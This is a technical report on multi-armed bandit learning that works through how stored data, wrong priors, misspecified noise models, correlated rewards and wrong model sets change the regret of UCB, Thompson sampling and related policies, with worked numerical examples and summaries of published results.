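Earlier rewards from the same bandit instance can replace all of the logarithmic exploration if their number grows as log T. The regret bounds in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History* then fall from logarithmic to constant.

In the running example, about 74 stored rewards from arm 2 cancel the leading term at T = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the horizon requires about 18 more. The learner doesn't know in advance which arm is inferior, so it would need that many from each arm.

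The figure of 74 comes from setting the two main terms in Cheung and Lyu's lower bound equal, 2 log T / Δ = m · Δ, where m is the number of stored rewards from arm 2. With more stored rewards than this, the bound no longer requires the number of new pulls to grow with log T. A particular policy may still explore, however, and the upper bound for MIN-UCB becomes constant only with nearly 5,000 stored rewards.

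A fixed number of stored rewards can still cover a very long horizon if the gap is wide. By the same formula, 200 stored rewards from arm 2 are enough up to about T = 70 billion. With a gap of 0.05, however, the learner needs about 7,370 for T = 10,000, and 200 make little difference.

A prior centred on arm 2's true mean can play the same role if its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/log T. At T = 10,000, the prior must count for 74 observations, which requires a standard deviation of about 0.12. The standard deviation must fall to 0.095 at T = 1,000,000.

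With a calibrated prior, both means are uncertain. If the prior means differ by 0.5, the probability that the favoured arm is worse falls roughly as exp(−n0/16). For T = 10,000, this probability reaches 1/T at about n0 = 147, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.08 for each arm. The learner can then play the favoured arm in every round, without learning anything, and keep its Bayes regret bounded. If the prior means are equal, a narrower prior only makes near-ties more common.

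### What past data can exclude

A prior estimated from past instances seldom justifies giving an instance zero probability. Suppose arm 2 was not the best arm in any of 1,000 past instances. The data are still compatible, at the 95% level, with arm 2 being best in 0.3% of instances. If arm 2 is better by 0.5 in those instances, a learner that never plays it loses up to 0.003 × 0.5 × T on average. This bound is 15 at T = 10,000, which may be less than the regret from exploring, but 1,500 at T = 1,000,000. The number of past instances would have to grow in proportion to T to keep this possible loss fixed.

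Knowing how the rewards arise is a better reason for exclusion. For instance, someone may have assigned a known set of payoffs to the arms in an unknown order.

If the prior excludes the true instance, more data may not correct the mistake. Suppose the learner is certain that one arm has mean 0.5 and the other 0, but the true means are 0.5 for arm 1 and 1 for arm 2. Rewards from arm 1 match what the learner expects of the best arm, so each pull makes it more confident in that arm. By a rough calculation, Thompson sampling starting from even odds settles on arm 1 in about one run in seven and then loses 0.5 in every later round, so the expected regret grows linearly.

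Giving the doubtful instance a small probability is much safer than ruling it out. The learner in the earlier example knows that arm 1 has mean 0.5 and believes that arm 2's mean is 0 rather than 1. If it gives the mean of 1 a probability of 1%, Thompson sampling first tries arm 2 after about 100 rounds on average, which adds about 50 to the regret if arm 2 is the better arm. Ruling out the mean of 1 would in that case add 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. If arm 2 is in fact worse, keeping the 1% probability adds only about 5 to the regret over the same horizon.

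## What does a wrong prior cost?

A learner can recover from a wrong prior if the prior gives the true instance some probability. But recovery may take a very long time if the prior underrates the best arm, because the learner then rarely plays the arm whose rewards would correct the mistake.

Suppose in the running example the prior puts arm 1's mean at −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the learner already knows that arm 2 has mean 0. Arm 1 is better but looks worse. While the learner plays arm 2, it sees no rewards from arm 1, so its beliefs about arm 1 remain those of the prior.

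### How long the best arm waits

An optimistic learner first tries arm 1 when that arm's upper bound reaches 0. With the usual Gaussian margin, this happens when

−0.5 + √(2 log t / n0) = 0

or t = exp(n0/8). Thompson sampling tries arm 1 when its draw for that arm exceeds 0. The probability of such a draw is Φ(−√n0/2) in each round, and the average wait is 1 divided by this probability.

| Prior strength n0 | Most regret a correct prior could save | First try with a Bayesian upper bound | Average first try with Thompson sampling |
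|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | round 4 | round 18 |
| 50 | 25 | round 520 | round 4,900 |
| 100 | 50 | round 270,000 | round 3.5 million |

As the prior strength n0 grows, the regret that a correct prior could avoid grows in proportion, but the time a learner with a wrong prior waits before trying arm 1 grows exponentially. Each round of waiting adds 0.5 to its regret. At T = 10,000, a learner with a wrong prior of strength n0 = 100 almost certainly never tries arm 1, which gives it a regret of 5,000. A correct prior could have reduced regret by at most 37, the value given by the Lai–Robbins formula.

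These waits are rough calculations for this report, not a published theorem. They assume independent Gaussian priors and a known mean for arm 2. If the learner had to estimate that mean too, arm 2's margin would delay the optimistic learner's first try of arm 1 to about round 50, 3,300 or 400,000. The calculation also uses log t in the upper bound, whereas Atsidakou and colleagues' version uses log T from the start, where T is the horizon. Their version therefore tries arm 1 immediately if the horizon is longer than the wait in the table, and never tries it otherwise.

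None of the waits depends on T, so over a long enough horizon the regret still grows as 4 log T, plus a constant loss from the wait.

Thompson sampling still plays arm 1 rarely after first trying it. With n0 = 50, one reward of 0.5 raises the arm's posterior mean only from −0.50 to −0.48, and the learner waits another 3,300 rounds on average before playing it again. If arm 1's rewards average exactly 0.5, its posterior mean reaches 0 after 50 pulls, and the waits before then add up to about 17,000 rounds. The optimistic learner mostly avoids these repeated waits because its margin depends on the number of rounds so far. After first trying arm 1 at round 520, it plays the arm again immediately unless the reward was below −0.25, which has a probability of 23%.

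Overrating an inferior arm adds much less regret, because the learner plays that arm and its rewards correct the error. Suppose the prior puts arm 2's mean at 1 instead of 0, an error of the same size. At T = 10,000, the noise-free calculation from the section on calibrated priors gives about 107 extra pulls of arm 2 for n0 = 50 and 190 for n0 = 100. The extra regret is 53 and 95, respectively.

If the prior were calibrated, the long waits would be too rare to matter much. With n0 = 50, arm 1's true mean lies seven prior standard deviations above the prior mean, and a calibrated prior would produce such an instance less than once in a trillion draws. Sellke and Valiant's factor-of-two guarantee for Thompson sampling averages over a calibrated prior, so it gives these instances almost no weight. The damage comes from a prior that is too narrow for its error. Halving the prior strength from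 100 to 50 gives up half the possible saving, but it reduces the optimistic learner's wait to its square root, from 270,000 rounds to 520.

### When one of two models is true

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, measured the quality of a prior by p, the probability it gives to the true model. They studied two arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learner with two candidate models of those rewards. Over all such pairs of models, they showed that the worst-case regret of Thompson sampling is of order

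- √(T/p) when p is small;
- √((1 − p) · T) when p is close to 1.

At T = 10,000, the first expression is 1,000 for p = 0.01 and the second is 10 for p = 0.99. These numbers show only how the regret scales, because the constant in the upper bound for small p is at least 1,490. The upper bounds hold only if no single reward favours one model over the other by more than a fixed factor.

The lower bound for small p comes from a problem in which the favoured arm gives no information about which model is true. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 + Δ in the true model and 0.5 − Δ in the false one, while arm 2 succeeds with probability 0.5 in both. A learner that believes the false model mostly plays arm 2 and initially plays arm 1 with probability p. At that rate, T rounds give it only about pT useful rewards, too few to detect a gap Δ of order 1/√(pT). The loss is then of order T/√(pT) = √(T/p).

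For p = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the gap in this construction is 0.035, and a learner that always played arm 2 would lose 354. The theorem guarantees a loss of only about 4, so its constant is loose too.

When p is close to 1, the best arm in the hard problem is a fair coin. The other arm is slightly worse in the true model and slightly better in the false one. The learner tests the other arm in only a fraction 1 − p of the rounds, so it also takes a long time to rule out the false model.

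Part of the upper bound follows from earlier results. The true model has weight p in the Bayes regret, so the regret on that model is at most the Bayes regret divided by p. Combined with Russo and Van Roy's entropy bound, this matches the order of Liu and Li's result for small p, except for an extra factor of √(log(1/p)). Liu and Li removed that factor by following the posterior from round to round.

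Their argument starts from the odds against the true model, (1 − p)/p. Let f(x) be the probability of a reward x from the arm just played if the true model holds, and g(x) its probability if the false one does. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by g(x)/f(x). Since the rewards really come from f, the average of this factor is

Σ f(x) · g(x)/f(x) = Σ g(x) = 1

The odds against the truth therefore stay the same on average, whichever arm the learner plays, which makes them a martingale. If p is the posterior probability of the truth, 1/p equals these odds plus 1, so it is a martingale too. A positive martingale rarely climbs far above its starting value, so the probability that the posterior probability of the truth ever falls from p to a lower level B is at most B/p. A posterior probability that starts at 0.1, for example, falls to 0.001 in at most 1% of runs.

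Liu and Li then follow the posterior probability of the truth until it either rises to 1.5p or falls to B.

1. Until then, its logarithm rises by at least BΔ²/16 per round on average. The expected number of rounds is therefore of order 1/(BΔ²), and they lose at most Δ each, or order 1/(BΔ) in total.
2. A fall to B has probability at most B/p. It can lose at most Δ in every remaining round, so it adds at most BΔT/p to the expected regret.
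3. Choosing B = √(p/T)/Δ makes both losses of order √(T/p).
4. If the probability rises to 1.5p, the argument starts again with a better prior. The bound for each stage is about 0.82 times the one before, so the sum over stages remains of order √(T/p). A separate argument covers the final stretch, once the probability has reached one third.

The prior probability of the exact true model predicts regret poorly when arms are independent. Suppose the prior for two coins gives equal probability to 100 possible success rates for each. The true pair then has probability 1/10,000, and √(T/p) equals 10,000 at T = 10,000, which is more than the largest possible regret. Yet Thompson sampling with a uniform prior has logarithmic regret, because it only has to find the better coin, not both exact rates. Liu and Li note that their lower bounds concern sets of models without such structure.

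For unstructured models, algorithms other than Thompson sampling may share this sensitivity to the prior. EXP4, which is designed for rewards that an adversary may choose, can also use the prior as its starting weights. Its worst-case bounds depend on p in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors. Liu and Li conjectured that no algorithm does better, especially with two arms and two models.

### Small errors over short horizons

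A prior estimated from past data may be only slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bounded the cost by the total-variation distance ε between the learner's prior and the true one. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If the best and worst arms' means never differ by more than B, using the wrong prior in Thompson sampling lowers its expected total reward by at most

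2T² · ε · B

where the expectation is over instances drawn from the true prior.

Thompson sampling chooses an arm in each round using one draw from the posterior. Given the same history, we can couple the draws of a learner with the right prior and one with the wrong prior so that they choose different arms with probability at most the distance between their posteriors. That distance is at most 2ε on average over histories, so the probability that the learners ever choose differently is at most 2Tε. After they do, the learner with the wrong prior can lose at most B in each of T rounds.

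No learner can lose more than BT, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2T). With T = 10 and ε = 0.005, it limits the loss to B, a tenth of the maximum. At T = 10,000, ε would have to be below 0.00005. The priors for arm 1 in the waiting example barely overlap with priors of the same width centred on 0.5, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is far above the largest possible loss.

Simchowitz and colleagues had short tasks in mind, such as a news site that makes a few recommendations before a new visitor leaves. For Gaussian priors, whose means have no fixed range, their bound has an extra logarithmic factor. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.5 by 0.01 gives ε = 0.008, so even a small error in the prior mean uses up much of the allowance.

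The factor T² is unavoidable in the worst case. When arm means lie between 0 and 1 and there are far more arms than rounds, some pairs of priors at distance ε produce a loss of about T²ε/2. Whether independent Gaussian priors can produce such a loss remains open.

The result also covers other algorithms whose choices change only slightly when their posterior changes slightly. It excludes, for example, a rule that always plays one particular arm if the prior gives that arm any chance of being best, because an arbitrarily small change in the prior can completely change what the rule does.

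### Earlier data that may be biased

A company launching a product in Singapore may have sales data from the United States. Ideally, its policy would benefit from those data if the two markets are alike and otherwise do as well as if it had ignored them. Cheung and Lyu proved that no policy can do both without some limit on how much the mean rewards in the two markets may differ.

Suppose the stored rewards come from arms with means 0.5 and 0. Today the means may be the same, or arm 2's mean may have risen to 0.6. The stored data have the same distribution in both cases, so only new pulls of arm 2 can distinguish them, however much data is stored. The stored rewards therefore no longer reduce the number of new pulls needed, which is about 74 at T = 10,000.

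The formal result assumes that the gap shrinks as T^(−β) for some β between 0 and ½, in which case plain UCB has regret of order T^β · log T. A policy that improves on this by some power of T when the stored data are accurate must have regret of order T^(1−β) on another instance with the same stored data. For β = ¼, this regret is of order T^(3/4), whereas UCB's regret with two arms never exceeds order √(T log T).

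The limit that makes the data usable is a number V for each arm, at least as large as the difference between the arm's old and new means. Cheung and Lyu's MIN-UCB policy uses it to compute two upper bounds for an arm with m stored and N new rewards:

- the ordinary bound from the new rewards alone;
- a warm-start bound, which adds to the average of all N + m rewards a margin based on N + m and an allowance for bias of V · m/(N + m).

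Each bound is very likely to lie above the arm's current mean, so the policy can use the smaller one as the arm's index. If V is large, the warm-start bound is the larger one, and MIN-UCB behaves like plain UCB.

How much a stored reward is worth depends on V and on the direction of the bias. For an inferior arm, let ω be V plus the old mean minus the new mean, which always lies between 0 and 2V. Arm a could be the best arm today only if its new mean were at least μ⋆, and its old mean would then have been at least μ⋆ − V. The arm's actual old mean is Δ − ω below that level. Evidence grows with the square of the distance, so if ω is less than Δ, each stored reward counts for (1 − ω/Δ)² of a new one, and the saving is

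m · Δ · (1 − ω/Δ)²

If ω is at least Δ, the stored data save nothing. The table applies this to the running example, with 50 stored rewards from arm 2, whose mean today is 0.

| Limit on the bias, V | Old mean of arm 2 | Value of a stored reward | Regret saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Data that underestimate an inferior arm's reward are more useful than unbiased data with the same V, because they make the arm easier to rule out. Cheung and Lyu's upper and lower bounds contain nearly the same saving term, so no policy with good regret on all the allowed instances can gain much more from the data. On the hardest instance for a given horizon, the data help only if V is below about √(K/T), which is 0.014 for two arms and T = 10,000.

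In tests on four Gaussian arms with 10,000 stored rewards each, averaged over 100 runs, MIN-UCB had less regret than plain UCB when V was small and the same regret when V was large. Policies that always used the stored data lacked this stability.

The guarantee requires V to be a true limit on the bias. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* tests what happens when V is too small. Arm 1 had a current mean of 0.6 and arm 2 had 0.5. The learner had 500 stored rewards from each arm and assumed that arm 1's mean had risen by at most 0.05. When arm 1's old mean was 0.49, this assumption was wrong, but the highest mean it allowed, 0.54, was still above arm 2's. Regret stayed logarithmic and was lower than that of KL-UCB without stored data. When the old mean was 0.40, the highest allowed mean was 0.45, so the learner played arm 2 in almost every round and its regret grew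 linearly.

*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* also reports that regret remained moderate when the stored rewards came from a 2,000-round run of KL-UCB. Arm 1 was clearly inferior in the old environment, so KL-UCB had played it rarely and recorded few misleading rewards.

### The least exploration that overturns a prior

The exponential waits come from the way a learner collects evidence. The amount of evidence it needs is much smaller, and Shufaro and colleagues derived a lower bound on the regret from collecting it. Their prior gives probability 1 − ε to the wrong arm being best and divides ε equally among the other K − 1 arms. The logarithm of the prior odds for the favoured arm against the true best arm is then

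L = log((1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε)

Rewards are 0 or 1, with success probability 0.5 + Δ/2 for the best arm and 0.5 − Δ/2 for the favoured one. Each play of either arm lowers the log-odds by Δ · log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)) on average. The proof assumes that the learner is never more likely to play an arm that it considers less likely to be best. Until the odds turn, it therefore makes at least half of these plays on the favoured arm. By the time the learner has identified the best arm with confidence 1 − δ, its expected regret is at least

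[(1 − δ) · L + 2 log(1/(2.4δ)) − 1] / [4 log((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ))]

In the chemotherapy example, the prior puts 80% probability on a wrong dose out of eight, the gap is 0.2 and the required confidence is 99%. The lower bound on regret is 6.0, equivalent to about 30 cycles at a dose with that gap. Most of this comes from the required confidence, since the same formula gives 20 cycles for a prior that treats all doses alike. If the prior put 99.9999% on the wrong dose, the bound would rise only to 68 cycles, because it grows with the logarithm of the odds. The formula does not guarantee that any policy attains this bound.

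Thompson sampling can incur much more regret when the favoured arm's rewards don't show that the prior is wrong. In the chemotherapy example they do, because the favoured dose fails more often than the prior predicts. In Liu and Li's hard problem, only the arm that seems inferior provides evidence. The number of rewards needed from that arm grows as log(1/p), but Thompson sampling takes about 1/p rounds to try it once.

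The waiting example has the same feature. With n0 = 50, about 50 rewards from arm 1 would raise its posterior mean to arm 2's, but Thompson sampling takes about 17,000 rounds to collect them and loses about 8,500 in the process. A learner could instead play arm 1 for the first 50 rounds, whatever its prior. If the prior were right and arm 1's mean were −0.5, this precaution would add only 25 to the regret.

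### Biased warm starts in simulation

Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared four ways of choosing actions after a biased warm start. Chen tested them on a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a description of the current situation before each choice. The average reward was a linear function of 128 features of the situation and the action. The stored data came from a policy that used distorted weights for these features, which biased the initial posterior. All four methods started from this posterior and played 200 rounds. The table gives their average regret over 20 runs.

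| Stored observations | Greedy | UCB | Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42.85 | 4.80 | 10.64 | 3.57 |
| 50 | 18.90 | 1.94 | 4.73 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

Information-directed sampling plays the action with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to expected information, here with 0.5 added to the information. It did best with 20 or 50 stored observations. With 100, the initial posterior was already accurate, and UCB did best. Thompson sampling had more than twice UCB's regret at every data size, which fits the longer waits in the running example.

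Optimism does not always protect against a neglected possibility. In another of Chen's tests, a default action always paid 1, while a second action paid either 2 or 0.2 throughout the run, with a 0.0066 probability that it paid 2. Trying it once would reveal which. A third action also revealed this but always paid 0.15 less than the best action. Over 500 rounds, UCB never left the default because its margin depended on the posterior standard deviation, which was too small. Its average regret was 3.31, the same as the greedy rule's, while Thompson sampling's was 1.79. Thompson sampling never used the third action because it was not the best in either case. Information-directed sampling used it once and had a regret of 0.15.

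A learner can also reduce the damage by treating a biased model's recommendations as uncertain. In their chemotherapy simulation, Shufaro and colleagues fitted the model to unrepresentative groups of patients. Following its recommended dose without further learning gave a regret of up to 3.60 over 11 cycles, compared with 1.83 when the fit was representative. Thompson sampling took its prior from a table estimating how likely each dose was to be best after a given recommendation. Its regret rose only from 1.66 with the representative fit to 1.83 with the unrepresentative fits, well below the 3.07 of a learner without the model.

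## What happens when the noise model or the tuning is wrong?

If the learner keeps playing an arm, the rewards eventually outweigh a wrong prior mean, but a wrong noise model distorts every update. Suppose the learner in the running example assumes a noise variance of 0.25 when the true variance is 1. It then treats each reward as the average of four, so its posterior for an arm is half as wide as it should be, whether it has played the arm 10 times or 10,000. This kind of error can change the rate at which regret grows.

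### Assuming the wrong variance

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, worked out the exact rate for two Gaussian arms with true variance σ². The learner assumes a variance of θ and uses either Thompson sampling with a flat prior or UCB with the margin √(2θ log t / N). Both policies have the same limits:

- If θ is below σ², log R(T) / log T tends to 1 − θ/σ², so regret grows roughly as T^(1 − θ/σ²).
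- If θ is at least σ², R(T) / log T tends to 2θ/Δ.

The table applies this to the running example, where σ² = 1 and Δ = 0.5. The last column uses only the leading term.

| Assumed variance θ | Growth of regret | Increase from T = 10,000 to T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | T^0.75 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | T^0.5 | 10-fold |
| 0.9 | T^0.1 | 1.6-fold |
| 1 | 4 log T | 1.5-fold, from 37 to 55 |
| 2 | 8 log T | 1.5-fold, from 74 to 111 |
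| 4 | 16 log T | 1.5-fold, from 147 to 221 |

The power of T comes from runs in which the best arm's early rewards are low. Suppose a UCB learner is given that arm 2 has mean 0, and the first reward from arm 1, the best arm, is negative. The learner returns to arm 1 when that reward plus √(2θ log t) reaches 0. If the reward is below −√(2θ log T), the learner never pulls arm 1 again within the horizon.

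With θ = 0.25 and T = 10,000, this threshold is −2.1. Arm 1's first reward falls below it with probability 0.0041, which adds about 20 to the average regret. At T = 1,000,000 the threshold is −2.6 and the probability drops to 0.00088, but the loss in such a run is a hundred times larger, so the added regret rises to about 440. With the correct variance, the added regret is 0.004 and 0.002, respectively. The probability of a start this bad falls roughly as T^(−θ/σ²), while the loss it causes grows in proportion to T, and their product is the rate in the theorem.

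Once θ reaches σ², these bad starts are too rare to affect the leading term. Raising θ further only adds pulls of the inferior arm, so the best setting for a very long horizon is θ = σ², at the edge of the region where regret grows as a power of T.

At shorter horizons, the best variance to assume can be lower. By a rough calculation for UCB in the running example at T = 10,000, assuming a variance of 0.5 lowers regret by about 15 through fewer wrong pulls and adds less than 10 through bad starts. The two effects become equal at around a million rounds.

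A learner that estimates the variance from past data will often underestimate it and explore too little. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the exploration setting θ. The first fits a single simulator to the past data and picks the θ that performs best in it. The second fits many simulators to resampled versions of the data and picks the θ with the best average performance. The second method leads to more exploration because a θ that explores too little does very badly in some of the simulators, which lowers its average.

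Guo and colleagues tested both methods with 25 past observations, a gap of 1, a noise standard deviation of 3 and 5,000 rounds. Averaging over simulators lowered the mean regret and cut its variance across runs from 1,137 to 573 for UCB and from 869 to 363 for Thompson sampling. They also proved that, for long horizons, regret never grows faster with averaging than with the single simulator. When the past data set is large, averaging has a probability of at least about one quarter of reducing regret growth from a power of T to logarithmic.

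### Heavy tails with the correct model

Bad starts remain a risk even when the noise model is right. Regret as defined so far is an average over runs, but a user who runs the policy once will also care about the loss in that run, which is the sum over arms of each arm's gap times the number of times it was actually pulled.

In a typical run, this loss is predictable. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, quote a central limit theorem for UCB and Thompson sampling with Gaussian arms. In the running example at T = 10,000, it gives a mean of 37 and a standard deviation of 17. Their own theorem concerns the rare runs with much larger losses. For Gaussian rewards with known variance, every policy that attains the Lai–Robbins constant satisfies

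P(loss in one run > x) ≈ 1/x

for x between any small positive power of T and a fixed share of T. The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides have a ratio that tends to 1.

The tail cannot be heavier than this because average regret is of order log T, and Markov's inequality then limits the probability of a loss proportional to T to order (log T)/T. To show that it cannot be lighter either, Fan and Glynn change the best arm's distribution. Suppose arm 1 had a mean of z, below arm 2's mean of 0. The policy would then play arm 1 only about 2 log T / z² times and spend almost all its rounds on arm 2. On the true instance, where arm 1's mean is 0.5, the same rewards from arm 1 are less probable by a factor of about

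exp(−(2 log T / z²) · (0.5 − z)²/2) = T^(−(0.5 − z)²/z²)

The exponent is −4 for z = −0.5, −1.56 for z = −2 and −1.10 for z = −10. It approaches −1 as z falls, so the most likely way to lose an amount proportional to T is for the best arm to give a few extremely low rewards early on. For an inferior arm to stay overrated that long, it would have to give unusually high rewards on a number of pulls proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T.

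With coins, no reward can be below 0, and the tail is somewhat lighter. For success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, Fan and Glynn's formula for KL-UCB gives an exponent of −log 0.5 / log 0.6 = −1.36, and their simulations over 5,000 rounds matched it. The exponent approaches −1 as the gap narrows.

A heavy tail matters most to someone who cares about more than the average loss. In the Gaussian case, the average squared loss grows at least roughly as fast as T, although one would expect growth of order log² T from typical runs.

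It also leaves no margin for error in the noise model. If the true variance is higher than the policy assumes, the tail exponent becomes −θ/σ², which is greater than −1, so rare large losses dominate the average. Fan and Glynn had already derived the resulting lower bound on regret for KL-UCB and Thompson sampling.

### Correlated rewards

A policy can fail even with the correct variance if an arm's successive rewards are correlated. Fan and Glynn considered Gaussian rewards that each depend partly on the arm's previous reward, with correlation ρ. When ρ is positive, low rewards tend to cluster, so a bad start is more likely than the learner assumes. Over many pulls, the variance of the average is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times its value for independent rewards.

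A correlation of 1/3 doubles the variance of the average, which has the same effect on the tail as assuming half the true variance. The average regret of a policy designed for independent rewards then grows at least about as fast as √T. The proof assumes that an arm's reward process moves forward only when the learner plays that arm.

Correlated coin flips can cause the same problem. If the best coin succeeds 80% of the time, the next best succeeds 70% of the time, and flips are independent, the tail exponent for KL-UCB is −1.34. If the best coin instead succeeds 85% of the time after a success and 60% after a failure, its long-run success rate is still 80%, but the exponent is −0.76 and average regret grows as a power of T.

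### Wider intervals and their price

The simplest remedy is to explore more than one would if the noise model were correct. Fan and Glynn divide the KL divergence in KL-UCB by 1 + b, which for Gaussian rewards is the same as multiplying the assumed variance by 1 + b. The tail exponent then falls to −(1 + b) or lower, and the constant multiplying log T in the average regret rises by a factor of exactly 1 + b.

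For Gaussian rewards in the running example, b = 1 raises the leading term at T = 10,000 from 37 to 74, but regret stays logarithmic even if the true variance is as high as 2. No other policy can get the lighter tail with a smaller increase in the leading term. Fan and Glynn proved that a policy must make at least 1 + b times as many wrong pulls as the usual lower bound requires if its probability of playing an inferior arm for a fixed share of the horizon falls at least as fast as T^(−(1 + b)) on every instance.

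Extra exploration also protects against correlated rewards. Fan and Glynn proved that regret stays logarithmic when rewards follow a Markov chain with finitely many values and b is large enough for the correlation. They did not prove this for correlated Gaussian rewards, but in simulations with 10,000 rounds, the wider intervals brought the tail exponent close to the intended −1.1 at all four correlations tested, from 0 to 0.45.

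Even when exploration is multiplied by a constant, the probability of regret proportional to T still falls only as a power of T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, showed a limit on how much any consistent policy can improve on this. If the probability is written as exp(−f(T)), then f(T) must grow more slowly than every positive power of T.

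They therefore gave up logarithmic regret on fixed instances but kept a good worst-case guarantee. Their policy explores more than standard UCB early in the horizon and less near the end. For two arms, its worst-case regret is of order √(T log T), and the probability of a loss proportional to T is at most exp(−c√T) for some constant c. No policy with worst-case regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, can make that probability fall faster. For K arms, an improved version limits the probability of losing more than x to roughly exp(−c · x/√(KT)).

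Some policies fall between these extremes. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, asked how light the tail can be if regret may grow as T^β on a fixed instance. If the learner knows the horizon, the best achievable probability of a loss above order T^β is about exp(−T^β), ignoring constants and logarithms inside the exponent. With β = 0, this probability does not decay exponentially, which agrees with the result for consistent policies. With β = 1/4, the exponent is of order 10 in magnitude at T = 10,000 and 32 at T = 1,000,000.

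On a fixed instance, a learner is less protected against large regret when the horizon is unknown. The probability that regret exceeds x is then about exp(−x^β). For β = 1/2, T = 10,000 and x = 1,000, the exponent has magnitude of order 32, compared with 100 when the horizon is known.

These policies do not require the noise variance as an input, although supplying it improves the constants. They are therefore attractive when the noise model is doubtful and a single bad run would do great harm. A user who repeats the same task thousands of times and trusts the noise model has less reason to accept their higher average regret.

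### Estimating the variance as well

A learner unsure of the variance could put a prior on it and estimate it along with the mean. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, found that the result depends on a choice that usually seems harmless. They considered prior densities proportional to

(σ²)^(−1 − α)

with a flat prior on the mean. Setting α = −1 gives a uniform prior on the variance. The reference prior, with α = 0, and the Jeffreys prior, with α = 1/2, are standard defaults for someone with no prior information.

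Thompson sampling attains the lower bound for unknown variances whenever the prior's parameter α is negative, as it is for the uniform prior. With the Jeffreys prior, its regret grows as a power of T. With the reference prior, its regret divided by log T stays above a positive constant that does not depend on the inferior arm's variance. The lower bound on this ratio approaches zero as that variance shrinks, so Thompson sampling with the reference prior does not attain the bound, at least when the inferior arm has little noise.

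The problem arises when an arm's early rewards are low and unusually close together, and the same is probably true for KL-UCB with unknown variances. Suppose that in the running example arm 1's first two rewards are −0.49 and −0.51, and the learner knows that arm 2's mean is 0. If the variance is known to be 1, Thompson sampling tries arm 1 again after about four rounds on average. With the Jeffreys prior, the learner infers that arm 1 has almost no noise and waits about 10,000 rounds on average. In about one run in 1,100, arm 1's first two rewards average −0.5 or less and lie within 0.02 of each other.

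To see why the sign of α matters, let S be the sum of squared deviations of an arm's first n rewards from their average. If the average is low, the expected wait for a high enough draw grows as S^(−(n − 1)/2 − α) when S is small. The probability density of S near zero is proportional to S^((n − 3)/2). Their product is proportional to

S^(−1 − α)

whatever n is. The area under this curve near zero gives the contribution of such starts to the average wait. It is finite if α is negative. Otherwise, the horizon caps the wait, and the contribution grows as log T for α = 0 and as a power of T for α above 0. With the Jeffreys prior and two starting pulls per arm, that power is √T.

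A prior with a negative α gives more weight to large variances, so the learner is slower to conclude that a poor arm is reliably poor. Honda and Takemura point out that the other priors do well in most runs, since their extra regret comes from rare but very large losses.

### When no model in the prior is true

Sometimes the learner starts with a short list of models that are all wrong. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify how Thompson sampling behaves with two arms and two wrong models. Each model's recommended arm is the one with the higher mean under that model.

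Rewards from an arm shift belief, on average, towards the model with the smaller KL divergence from the arm's true distribution. With Gaussian rewards of known variance, this is the model whose predicted mean for that arm is closer to the true mean. The long-run outcome depends on which arm each model recommends and which model that arm's rewards support. The table illustrates each case for the running example, with true means of 0.5 and 0 and even prior odds.

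| Case | Means under model A | Means under model B | Long-run behaviour | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.2 | Always plays arm 1 | 0 |
| Self-confirming | 0.5 and −1 | −0.5 and 0 | Settles on A in half the runs and on B in the other half | 0 or 0.5 |
| Uniform dominance | 1.5 and −1 | 0.2 and 0.3 | Settles on B and plays arm 2 | 0.5 |
| Self-defeating | 1.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 | Keeps switching between the arms | 0.25 |

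In the self-confirming case, each model is accurate about the arm it recommends and underestimates the other. Whichever model gets ahead early, the learner therefore pulls the arm that model recommends and collects data that supports it. The earlier example of a learner that wrongly excluded the true instance is one such case.

In the self-defeating case, each model predicts too high a reward for the arm it recommends. Playing that arm yields lower rewards than predicted, which shifts belief to the other model, whose recommended arm then falls short in the same way. The learner's beliefs keep shifting between the models however much data it collects, but the probability distribution of those beliefs converges, so each arm gets a fixed share of the rounds in the long run.

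Both examples have an expected regret of about 2,500 at T = 10,000, but their risks differ. With the self-confirming models, half the runs have almost no regret and the other half have nearly 5,000, while with the self-defeating models nearly every run has close to 2,500.

Dai and colleagues list zero average regret for uniform dominance, where one model fits better on both arms, because they assume that the better model recommends the best arm. That assumption fails in the table's example, where model B predicts both means more accurately than model A but puts them in the wrong order. Even when the models agree, they may both recommend the inferior arm.

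Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a firm that chooses between a high and a low price. The firm has two models of demand, one more optimistic than the other, and both are wrong about how strongly buyers respond to price. If both underestimate the response, the high price can sell less than either model predicts, which supports the pessimistic model, under which the low price is better. The low price can then sell more than either predicts, which supports the optimistic model. The firm then keeps switching between the two prices forever, although demand never changes. If both models overestimate the response, this cycle cannot occur, and the firm eventually settles on one price, possibly the wrong one.

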